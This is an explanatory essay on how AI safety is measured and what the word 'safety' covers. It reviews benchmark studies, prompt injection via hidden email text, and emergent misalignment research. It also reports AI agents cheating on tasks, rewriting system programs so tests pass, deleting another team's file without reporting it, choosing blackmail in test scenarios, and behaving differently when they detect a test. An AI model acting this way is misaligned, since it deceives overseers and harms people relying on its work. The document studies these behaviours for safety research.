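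Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe records that a model labels correctly, separates them better, giving o3-mini 0.76, Llama-3.1-8B 0.52 and the program that always answers "unsafe" 0.5. Here too, the formula affects whether the benchmark appears to measure capability. On the same answers, balanced accuracy correlated at +0.71 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the share of safe records labelled correctly correlated at only +0.16.

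### Where scores agree, and how firmly

Wang and colleagues did find one strong agreement, between AgentHarm and a test they ran using 50 forbidden requests, each wrapped in three published jailbreaks. To keep general ability from creating a false match, they removed the part of each ranking that knowledge tests could predict and correlated what was left. The correlation across 19 models was +0.72. However, the models came from only eight developers, and resampling by developer gave a plausible range of +0.17 to +0.97.

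Both tests measure whether a model does something harmful when a user asks it to. Their agreement suggests that each measures this behaviour reasonably well, but the agreement doesn't extend to harm that nobody asks for. In a third test, models made decisions in fictional stories where they could blackmail somebody or leak information. The adjusted correlation between AgentHarm scores and good behaviour in those stories was only +0.13, too weak to distinguish from chance.

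Among the first 21 models tested on the stories, the more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and good behaviour. Wang and colleagues then added 19 more models, some of them newer, and the correlation weakened to −0.16 across all 40. Among the 19 additions alone it was +0.07. However, the range for the change in correlation, −0.25 to +0.78, includes zero. The larger set makes the pattern look less general but doesn't rule it out.

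An earlier pattern disappeared when more models were tested. Among seven models, those that did well on AgentHarm tended to do badly at recognising harmless records (a correlation of −0.64), which looked like a trade-off between refusing crime and avoiding false alarms. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Any claim about how two safety tests relate therefore needs many more than seven models.

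### What the reviews of benchmarks found

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 safety benchmarks for agents in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* and reached a similar conclusion with newer models, but one of their results looks wrong. They ran twelve models on four benchmarks and calculated a Kendall's W of 0.10. Kendall's W is 1 if all the tests rank the models identically and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

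Two of the four benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, test whether agents obey hidden instructions, and their results conflict. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed almost all of the hidden instructions on AgentDojo and none on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues suggest that highly capable agents follow every instruction, including hidden ones, but this doesn't explain why the same agents resisted on InjecAgent. The AgentDojo scores may instead be reversed, so that agents recorded as obeying actually resisted. Flipping the scores would change the strongest correlation between any two of the tests from −0.53 to +0.53, and the four tests would agree much better. Wang and colleagues' comparison of 18 models doesn't use AgentDojo, so it is more reliable evidence that safety tests disagree.

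The review's survey of how the benchmarks work doesn't depend on those runs. Of the 40 benchmarks, 24 measure only unsafe behaviour, not whether the agent still does its job. None mainly tests reliability, such as whether an agent stays safe when somebody rewords a request.

InjecAgent had a further problem in these runs, because ten of the twelve models had an attack success rate of zero and it couldn't rank them. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found similar crowding on an older set of 1,000 hostile prompts, where 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95. Scores of 0.957 and 0.999 look alike, but they mean 43 failures and one failure. To separate such models, Spagliardi and colleagues borrowed a method from school testing that gives more weight to informative questions:

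probability of a safe answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's "safety ability", b is the difficulty of the prompt, and a is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. A prompt that every model handles safely does not help rank them. The method can make a benchmark more precise and much cheaper to run, but it estimates a separate θ for each benchmark. Spagliardi and colleagues warn against treating these estimates as measures of one shared ability, because the benchmarks target different harms.

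*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest review, covering 210 safety benchmarks. The review found that 81% test only for dangers their makers already knew about, and 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for their grades.

A failure rate also leaves out how often the situation arises, so Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

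expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on sexual content. Requests for sexual content were also far more common in a collection of real conversations, at 5.93% compared with 0.05% for self-harm. The formula multiplies the failure rate by how common each type of request is. Out of all requests, it gives about one self-harm failure per 100,000 and nine sexual-content failures per 1,000, a ratio of roughly 800. (Yu and colleagues print a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from their formula.) These figures don't measure risk, because one bad answer about self-harm may do more damage than hundreds of explicit stories. The formula also assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse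 as the test prompts.

A model's potential harm also depends on how many people use it. In a trial benchmark about suicide attempts by American teenagers, Yu and colleagues found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic each gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time, but they estimated the potential harm from OpenAI's model at about 14 times as high, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The harm estimate is useful to a regulator deciding where to look first, while the rate of inadequate replies is more relevant to a parent choosing between the two chatbots.

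### Gray Swan's tracker

The security firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, on 1 December 2026. The tracker applies the same tests to models from many companies, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. The firm is not fully independent, since OpenAI has also used it to test GPT-6 Astra. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports, and it shows the results separately instead of combining them into one safety score.

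One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives an example in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without reporting this. Three of the newest models compare as follows, and lower is better throughout:

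| Model | Jailbreaks for chemical weapons that work, per attempt | Jailbreaks for biological weapons that work, per attempt | Runs in which the agent cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The models rank in the same order in all three columns. This is weak evidence that the tests measure the same thing, because two unrelated tests would agree on the order of three models one time in six, and two of these models come from the same company. A developer that works hard on preventing jailbreaks may also work hard on preventing cheating. Wang and colleagues found that models of similar ability differed in safety from one developer to another, which fits that explanation.

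Cheating rates vary widely across the list. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Objections to a few scenarios could not plausibly account for the gap between 4% and 60%, though they might well account for the gap between 0.8% and 1.1%.

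Gray Swan lists cheating under loss of control, one of its catastrophic risks. The reasoning, given in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), is that cheating when little is at stake is a warning about "settings where the stakes are higher". InternetUA cites some support from Anthropic, whose researchers found in August that models which learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. That makes cheating a reasonable warning sign, but it doesn't show that a model which cheats half as often is half as likely to sabotage its developer.

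A cheating rate also depends on the tasks and the other agents around it. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that when the AI Security Institute tested earlier models on hacking exercises in July, Claude models cheated least, at 7.8% and 9.1%, while OpenAI's ranged from 11.4% to 14.1%. The newest OpenAI models did best on Gray Swan's ordinary tasks. The two tests used different models and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other, but they shouldn't be combined in one ranking.

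Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Most agents that rarely cheated alone did cheat after seeing a teammate do it. The rate was 94% when they had seen the teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected it. An agent's low rate of cheating alone may therefore not carry over to a team, as OpenAI found when its agents began leaving notes for each other.

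Cheating is also hard to count. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) warns that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable. The benchmark's tasks therefore contain planted loopholes, and a program can detect when an agent uses one.

### When one score is enough

In all three of Wang and colleagues' tests, o3-mini beat Llama-3.3-70B by a wide margin, so a developer choosing between those two could have used any one of the tests. But nobody could have known this without running all three, and Llama-3.1-8B ranked first or last depending on the test.

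A single score is most useful when the buyer is worried about a particular harm and the test closely resembles it. If the hospital wants an assistant to read its inbox, the scores for resisting hidden instructions are a good reason to prefer GPT-4.1-nano (0.94) to Llama-3.1-8B (0.32). The hospital should still check that the assistant can do the work, since an agent that ignored every email would resist every attack. The 0.94 is also no reason to let strangers give the assistant tasks, because GPT-4.1-nano completed much of the harmful work on AgentHarm.

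A developer that claims progress on safety should show that scores improve between models of similar ability, or on a test where scores don't simply rise with ability. Otherwise, the new model may be safer in the respect tested because it is more capable rather than because of the developer's safety work.

A bad score can justify restricting a model more easily than a good score can justify approving it. Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions in the fictional stories. That would be reason enough for the hospital to keep it away from patient records until somebody had explained the result, even if it did well on other tests. o3-mini made such choices in only 1% of its decisions, but the hospital would still have to test it for wrong doses before letting it order medicines.

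## When is ordinary harm reduction mistaken for protection against catastrophe?

It is easy to conclude too much from a good refusal score. The faulty argument runs like this:

1. The new model is safer than the old one, because it refuses more bad requests.
2. Safety is what prevents an AI catastrophe.
3. Therefore the new model makes a catastrophe less likely.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because "safer" in the first line and "safety" in the second refer to different things. A model is "safer" in the first line if it gives fewer harmful answers, most of which concern abuse, self-harm or ordinary crime. "Safety" in the second line means that a model gives no real help in causing mass death, and that people can still correct it or switch it off.

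Treating a reduction in everyday harm as protection against catastrophe repeats the hospital salesperson's equivocation on a larger scale, though people who do this usually believe what they're saying. Their conclusion may be true, but they haven't given a reason to think that whatever reduced the everyday harm also reduces the catastrophic one. Using the word "safety" for both makes it easy to miss that the reason is absent.

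### The origin of "safetywashing"

Adam Scholl's post *Safetywashing*, published on the forum LessWrong on 1 July 2022, adapted its title from "greenwashing". Scholl's example of greenwashing was an oil company that reportedly spends little on a two-acre butterfly reserve and many millions on advertising it. Scholl expected that as AI alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would present their projects as more helpful to it than they were. Scholl found few earlier uses of "safetywashing", but a commenter remembered hearing it often among people who worked on AI ethics in 2018, so Scholl may have popularised the term without being the first to use it.

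Scholl's main example was a start-up that planned to train models to use every kind of software, and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood the company's argument, the work would collect feedback about what people want, which helps with alignment. Scholl suspected that the work would do more harm than good, but had not spoken to anyone at the company and allowed that it might have a better argument.

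The discussion under the post included a second case, this one about researchers. Dan Hendrycks, who works on AI safety, recommended a questionnaire in which researchers explain how their paper reduces existential risk. Another commenter replied that such forms would mostly increase safetywashing, and pointed to one of Hendrycks' own papers, on forecasting. The answer given in its questionnaire was that better forecasts would help political leaders cope with the turbulence AI causes. The commenter had spent two years building a forecasting platform and had concluded that the work didn't matter much for alignment. One of Hendrycks' colleagues answered that researchers would make such claims to funders anyway, and that the form at least puts them in writing where others can attack them, as the commenter had just done. Hendrycks later helped measure safetywashing as a coauthor of the study by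 Ren and colleagues, which found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability.

*Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) lists tactics companies might use, including talking about "safety" when they mean that their AI is unbiased and not hateful. The faulty argument makes the same switch in meaning. A commenter on the post disputed the example and added that greenwashing is easier to prove, because anybody can look up a company's carbon emissions but nobody yet knows the correct approach to AI safety. That is a good reason to be careful about accusing a company of safety-washing, since it can be sincerely wrong about what prevents a catastrophe.

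### Ten harmful answers instead of a hundred

Suppose a model used to refuse 90% of bad requests and now refuses 99%. If 1,000 distressed teenagers each ask it once about self-harm, 10 get a harmful answer, down from 100.

An attacker who wants instructions for a pathogen needs only one answer and can keep asking. If every try has the same 1% chance of success and the tries are independent,

chance of at least one success in 500 tries = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

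With the old model, the attacker's chance of success was practically 100%. Cutting harmful answers by nine tenths lowered that chance by less than one percentage point. To reduce it to 1%, developers would need a model that fails only about once in 50,000 tries.

Independence means that an attacker can learn nothing about the next try from the result of the last one. This is rarely quite true, and the 99% average is compatible with other patterns. Perhaps all ten harmful answers were insults and the model refuses every request about pathogens, so 500 tries at getting help with pathogens would all fail. Or perhaps the model has a single weakness, such as requests in a rare language, and an attacker who finds it succeeds every time. Attackers also learn from refusals, so their later tries may be better.

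The calculation also assumes that nobody intervenes. Suppose the company closes an account after 20 bad requests. Alternatively, suppose it sets no limit, but its monitors have a 5% chance of catching the attacker after each refusal. If s is the chance that a try works and m is the chance that a refused try gets the attacker caught, the attacker eventually succeeds with probability

s / (s + (1 − s) × m)

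| What the company does | Attacker's chance if the model refuses 90% | Attacker's chance if it refuses 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Allows 500 tries | Almost 100% | 99.3% |
| Bans the account after 20 tries | 88% | 18% |
| Catches the attacker after 5% of refusals | 69% | 17% |

With bans or monitoring in place, the better refusals make a large difference, because the attacker is stopped before an attempt succeeds. But an attacker with 25 accounts has 500 tries again, unless the company can tell that the accounts belong to one person. Somebody who runs a downloaded model on their own computer faces no bans.

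### When the inference holds

Less everyday harm is good evidence of less catastrophic risk if the same mechanism causes both, and if the fix keeps working when models become more capable, when someone attacks it, and when a model detects that it is being tested.

Hidden instructions can cause ordinary or catastrophic harm through the same mechanism. If a hospital's AI assistant obeys instructions hidden in an email as white text, an attacker can use that weakness to steal a patient list. An attacker could use the same weakness in a laboratory's assistant to order dangerous genetic material. Training assistants to ignore such text helps prevent both attacks, while training them not to use slurs has no obvious effect on either.

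The hospital's dose ceiling shows that a safeguard can depend on what an AI is unable to do. The ceiling blocks a tenfold overdose, however capable the assistant is in other ways, as long as the assistant can't edit the ordering software. An agent that is good at finding software flaws might be able to edit it, and a safeguard that had worked for years could then fail even though no person had changed it.

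A fix can also work only during testing, because some models recognise tests and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

### Emergent misalignment

The best evidence that small and large misbehaviour can share a mechanism comes from an experiment first released in February 2025. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a little extra training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to recommend violence, praise Nazi ideas and state that AI should enslave humans when asked questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected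 questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. On a broader set of 48 questions, the rate was 6%, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. It didn't occur when they trained the model on secure code, or on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, such as for a class. So they suspect the apparent intent behind the training answers matters more than the code itself.

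They also trained some models to stop refusing harmful requests. These complied but did not become broadly misaligned. The models trained on insecure code still refused most explicit harmful requests, but they told users who hadn't asked for anything harmful that humans should be enslaved. A developer who checked only refusal scores would have rejected the first group and approved the second, even though only the second had become hostile.

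Researchers disagree about the mechanism. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the effect to a pattern of internal activity that exists before the fine-tuning and corresponds to a kind of character. Suppressing the pattern during training prevented the broad misalignment, and adding it to a model without the fine-tuning produced it. If that is right, a single defect could cause bad code, bad advice and more serious harm.

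Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model's character changes. They measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. Closer questions got worse answers after training, and the correlation between distance and misbehaviour averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Changing only the format of the training data, for instance by rewriting medical advice as code, cut the misalignment by about half. In one model, the internal change caused by training on bad medical advice had almost nothing in common with the change caused by insecure code. When they removed the insecure-code pattern from the model trained on medical advice, it misbehaved more. A developer therefore could not assume that a fix for one kind of misalignment would work on another.

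The effect also varies a great deal between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour. Their score is the share of the remaining room for misbehaviour that the training used up:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that goes from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. Average shifts ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, though the fine-tuning method reaches only part of Qwen's unusual network, which may explain why it appeared almost unaffected. In the other seven models, deception shifted by between 0.33 and 0.64. Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons shifted least overall, and never by more than 0.18. The models already deceived often before the training, which makes their deception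 shifts look larger than the raw changes. Even so, the effects of narrow bad training seem to spread much more readily to deception than to help with weapons, and the faulty argument depends on their spreading to weapons.

The method of training matters too. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models by trial and error on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. Both learned to cheat. One often wrote "let's cheat" first, and sometimes replaced basic system programs so that every test reported success. Yet both models scored about the same as before on tests of broader misbehaviour, but became broadly misaligned when researchers trained them directly on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might have changed the result.

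The effect does not vary with capability in a simple way. Betley and colleagues found it nearly absent in weaker models, at about 20% in GPT-4o and at about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models and found no clear relationship with size, and the two newest models shifted least.

Ordinary safety training can hide misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tried three common remedies, including further training on helpful, honest and harmless examples. The treated models could pass standard tests, but they showed the same broad misalignment as untreated ones when a prompt contained certain cues. Dubiński and colleagues warn of a "false sense of security", since developers can't list all the cues in advance.

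Filtering out bad content has a similar weakness. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. Misalignment could still pass to the second model, even though a moderator would have found nothing to remove from the remaining sequences.

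Emergent misalignment therefore partly meets the shared-mechanism condition. A model that starts giving carelessly harmful advice is worth checking for worse faults, but a rising refusal rate is poor evidence that it has none.

### Two grades for each company

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, grades companies separately on everyday and extreme dangers. For the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts assessed nine companies in six areas. One area, "Current harms", covers results on safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks, serious incidents and military use. Another, "Existential safety", covers a company's strategy for keeping control of very capable AI, its monitoring of models it uses internally, and its research.

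| Company | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Z.ai | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C− | F |
| Meta | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | D− | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

No company did better on existential safety than on current harms. Alibaba Cloud is the clearest example of why good results on current harms don't show that a company is prepared for catastrophe. Reviewers thought its benchmark results were stronger than expected but found little sign that it had engaged with existential risk. One reviewer also accused companies of "safety-washing" when they promote their products as safer than rivals' despite marginal differences on the largest risks.

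The two columns rise together to some extent, since the same three companies lead both. That could mean everyday safety work helps with the larger problem. It could also mean rich companies do more of everything and publish more about it, which would raise their grades because the grades rest largely on what companies publish. The size of the gap is hard to interpret, because one column is mostly about how products have behaved and the other is mostly about preparations for models that don't exist yet.

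Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. One would expect such a panel to give harsh grades for existential safety, whether or not they are deserved. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights. It argued that its customers can add whatever controls their work requires, and that open models that outsiders can inspect are a check on a few companies deciding in secret what is safe for everyone. The concern about power is reasonable, but releasing the weights doesn't help against the attacker with 500 tries, because nobody can ban an attacker from using a downloaded model.

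### What everyday safety work builds

People who work on everyday harms can reasonably reply that their work produces methods, experienced staff and institutions that will be needed against larger dangers, and that nobody can create these in the week before a crisis.

The refusal calculation supports them, since adding bans cut the attacker's chance of success from 99.3% with refusals alone to 18%. Trust and safety teams developed account bans and abuse monitoring to stop spammers and fraudsters. A company without such a team would have to develop those tools while the attacker was already trying.

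Training methods may carry over as well. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the reverse of emergent misalignment. They started with a small model that tried to help with everything, and fine-tuned copies of it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 good responses to requests from one category, either harassment or illegal acts. They removed any harassment examples that also involved weapons. The copies became safer on a general benchmark and in the excluded categories, so training against harassment also made the model better at handling requests about weapons.

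This is the most direct evidence that the faulty argument sometimes reaches a true conclusion. However, the model had only 7 billion parameters and began with no safety training, so it had far more room to improve than a frontier model that already refuses nearly all harmful requests. The benchmark also tested how the model answered requests, not whether people could keep control of it. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) has a similar aim but uses a different method, rewarding beneficial traits directly.

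The answer is about preparedness, so it doesn't support the claim about the new model. Well-trained nurses help a hospital cope better with an epidemic, but their training doesn't make an epidemic less likely to start. The benefit also isn't automatic. A company that credits its moderation team with reducing catastrophic risk should be able to name the tools it has reused for that purpose and show that they worked there too.

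### Catastrophic risk as a pretext for censorship

The same ambiguity leads some opponents of content moderation to make the opposite mistake and dismiss warnings about weapons or loss of control as an excuse for censorship. Developers made that suspicion easier to believe by making racial and gender bias major targets of their early safety work on language models.

The suspicion that a safety rule is meant to control speech may be correct about a particular rule. A government could cite bioweapons to justify restrictions on political satire, and reading what the rule forbids would reveal this. A duty to protect a model's weights from thieves restricts nobody's opinions. A filter that blocks questions about viruses obstructs some lawful research, so its defenders have to show that it prevents enough harm to justify that. But bad motives are not evidence about the danger itself, because a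 model could help somebody grow a pathogen even if every official who mentioned pathogens secretly wanted to control speech.

This mistake could lead people to remove protections against catastrophe. For example, a government that dislikes models' refusals on political subjects might tell developers to strip the "safety training" from the models it buys. A developer who took the order literally would also remove the refusals about nerve agents.

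The experiments on emergent misalignment give some support to critics of content rules. The models that Betley and colleagues trained to comply with harmful requests did not turn hostile, which suggests that a developer can probably let a model tell ruder jokes without making it hostile to people. But those models did comply with the harmful requests, so the developer would have to relax refusals one subject at a time and then check that the model still refuses dangerous requests.

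## Should "AI safety" be kept broad, narrowed or replaced?

Because "safety" has so many meanings, some people treat a drop in insulting AI output as progress in reducing extinction risk, and others dismiss warnings about pathogens as censorship. A better definition or a different name might prevent both mistakes. Some philosophers want "AI safety" to cover every harm from AI. Many people who fear extinction want a name for that danger alone, and others would stop using the word "safety".

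### Counting every harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the fullest argument for keeping the term broad. They define AI safety research as any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and deploying AI systems. They think many researchers would agree with this definition but ignore it in practice, for example by treating a paper on biased hiring software as part of some other field.

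They ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have, whether or not people use it now, and judge the candidates by two tests. The concept should explain what the field's central projects have in common, and using it should help reduce the harm AI causes. A definition can affect harm because a field's boundaries influence which projects win grants and which experts governments consult.

One rival conception limits AI safety to catastrophes from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that most technical work in the field consists of experiments on present models, and that a method for resisting hostile inputs has no special connection with catastrophe. Models also produce hate speech for the same reason they produce bomb-making instructions, because their training data contained both. The narrow conception also gives researchers credit for their beliefs. If two teams run similar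 experiments and only one presents its results as a step towards controlling future AI, only that team's work counts as "safety" research.

Another rival proposal is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. This would exclude important work that doesn't use engineers' methods, such as philosophical arguments about whether intelligent machines would seek power and proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them.

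Harding and Kirk-Giannini do well on their first test, but on the second they assume much of what they set out to prove. They imagine a research community that adopts the broad definition and funds each project according to how much harm it should prevent. That community would obviously do well, but adopting a definition doesn't make funders good at judging projects.

Suppose a funder must choose between two proposals. The first will almost certainly prevent 100 deaths a year from medical AI. The second would lower the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people by one in a million, which would save 8,000 lives a year on average. The second is 80 times as good if that estimate is right, but worse than the first if the estimate is more than 80 times too high. Nobody can check the estimate by counting deaths, so a committee that likes measurable results would probably choose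 the first proposal even if the estimate were right.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect it doesn't. The disagreement is therefore mostly about numbers like the one in a million, which a definition of "safety" can't supply.

Their definition leaves out much of AI ethics, including who may legitimately hold power, justice for people whom AI has already harmed, openness valued for its own sake, and ways AI could help people flourish. If a hospital secretly let an AI system decide which patients get a bed, the patients could reasonably object even if the system chose as well as the doctors had.

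This gap helps explain why some critics distrust even a broad definition. At the time of the Bletchley summit, Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, spoke about threats to individuals, communities and institutions as well as to humanity. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, complained that the speech still anchored policymaking to "safe AI".

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also conclude that research on social and catastrophic harms should appear at the same conferences, and that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. The second recommendation doesn't follow from the definition, because a single field can still be divided among specialist teams, as hospitals do with cardiology and dermatology.

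### How broad is the research already?

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, examined what AI safety researchers study. They searched two academic databases for work on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and found 2,666 papers. They found 117 more by following references from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 after discarding those that were not mainly about AI, had no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use.

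Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that causes a model to make mistakes. The rarest was undesirable behaviour, which includes the few papers directly about existential risk and work on agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of ordinary technological safety. They argue that equating it with preventing extinction may exclude researchers who approach it differently, mislead the public, and lead people who doubt the forecasts of extinction to resist safety measures in general.

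The counts depend heavily on the search terms. A search for "robust" will find many papers about noisy data whose authors may never have called their work AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out online forums, where much of the writing on extinction appears, and that their search ended on 1 November 2023. The review is good evidence that researchers study robustness and reliability for safety reasons. It is weak evidence on whether discrimination belongs under the same heading, because the search didn't include words such as "fair" or "bias".

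Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson asked for a broader method as well as a broader list of harms. They argued in *Science* in July 2023 that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate. They noted in the abstract, reproduced in the Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?*, that large companies were reportedly investing in that agenda while cutting their trust and safety teams. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which Lazar describes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* as considering the risks of an AI system within the social systems it is part of.

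At the hospital, a sociotechnical study would cover the pharmacists as well as the model. If managers dismissed half the pharmacists because the assistant was doing well, each of the others would have twice as many orders to check. They would probably miss more wrong doses, even though the model hadn't changed. The same approach works for catastrophic risk. Researchers could ask, for example, whether overworked staff would notice a model evading its monitors. People can therefore accept the method without deciding how many harms to call "safety".

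### The case for narrowing

Albergotti argues that no single organisation could deal with every effect of AI, just as a workplace safety agency could not also check every product and cut carbon emissions. Albergotti also argues that one term should not cover all those effects. The comparison supports dividing the work better than it supports narrowing the term. The United States has separate agencies for workplace injuries and job discrimination, yet lawyers call the whole subject employment law. Still, a broad term can lead to a broad mandate. Albergotti reported that the American AI Safety Institute's mandate ran from nuclear weapons to privacy to workforce skills.

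A second argument for narrowing the term is political. Someone who attended a US advisory committee's meeting in March 2024 told Albergotti about a fear that "AI safety" would come to mean what conservatives call "woke AI". If it did, opponents of content moderation might also reject work on biological weapons. The fear was reasonable, since the American and British governments both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names the following year. But the British institute gave up its work on bias and kept its research on catastrophic risk, so the broad term did less damage there than supporters of a narrower term had feared.

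Each camp also suspects the other of trying to take control of the term. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that bias researchers might be broadening it "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes the opposite accusation, that people worried about extinction "hijack" the conversation and draw attention and money away from present harms.

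Nelson gave Albergotti a more innocent explanation, that academics and trust and safety teams had always worked with a broad definition and the British government had then tried to narrow it. Nelson is right that many people were already working on a wide range of harms, but the early papers that used the phrase "AI safety" were about superintelligence.

In the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023), Tasioulas complains that the Bletchley declaration stretched safety to "all values under the sun", but he also hopes the wider wording amounts to an admission that the focus on existential risk was too restrictive, so he is not simply asking for a narrower definition. Brent Mittelstadt, another Oxford professor, complains on the same page that the summit defined safety too narrowly, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism. Both could be right, because the declaration's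 wording was much broader than the summit's main business.

In *To the shoemakers and the ship builders*, Tasioulas (2025) rejected the idea that any "single master-concept", such as safety, trustworthiness or human rights, holds the key to AI ethics. His objection is a serious problem for very broad definitions of safety, because values conflict. A company that reads every private conversation will catch more people trying to make weapons, but it will also invade everybody's privacy. If safety includes privacy, then reading the conversations and not reading them are both "safer", and the company needs other words to describe what it is giving up.

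### A name for the worst risks

If "safety" stays broad, people who work on extinction risk need a name for their own subject. Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, questioned whether "safety" is the right word for it in *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (2022), posted under the username So8res. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. Soares worried that "safety" suggests a useless machine that never does any damage, when the aim is a powerful one that leads to a good future.

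Soares nevertheless offered a definition, adapted from Yudkowsky, under which an AGI is "safe" if its release has at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. That risk is absurdly high by engineering standards, since even a 50% chance of exactly a billion deaths is an expected loss of 500 million lives. Soares was not suggesting that anyone should accept it, but reasoned that a team able to get a really powerful system down to 50% would have solved most of the problem and could then reduce the risk much further fairly easily. The definition is of little use to readers who doubt that prediction.

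One commenter, David Johnston, asked whose estimate the 50% was, and whether two such systems in parallel worlds would have only a 25% chance of both killing a billion people. The chance would be 25% if each system's behaviour depended on a separate coin toss, but still 50% if the only uncertainty was whether the developers' method worked, because both systems would then succeed or fail together.

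Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, was willing to use "AGI existential safety" until somebody found a better term. But he noted that many people take "existential risk" to mean only extinction, when it also includes a future that turns out far worse than it could have been. Another commenter, ThomasW, preferred to keep "safety" because it at least starts from the idea of AI causing unintended harm, which makes it fairly easy to explain extinction as an extreme hazard.

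The main alternatives all have drawbacks:

| Name | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| AGI safety | Excludes ordinary accidents, such as a self-driving car's crash | People disagree about what counts as AGI, and a specialised model could also help someone make a pathogen |
| AGI existential safety | Makes the stakes clear | Leaves out a disaster that kills a million people but doesn't threaten humanity's future |
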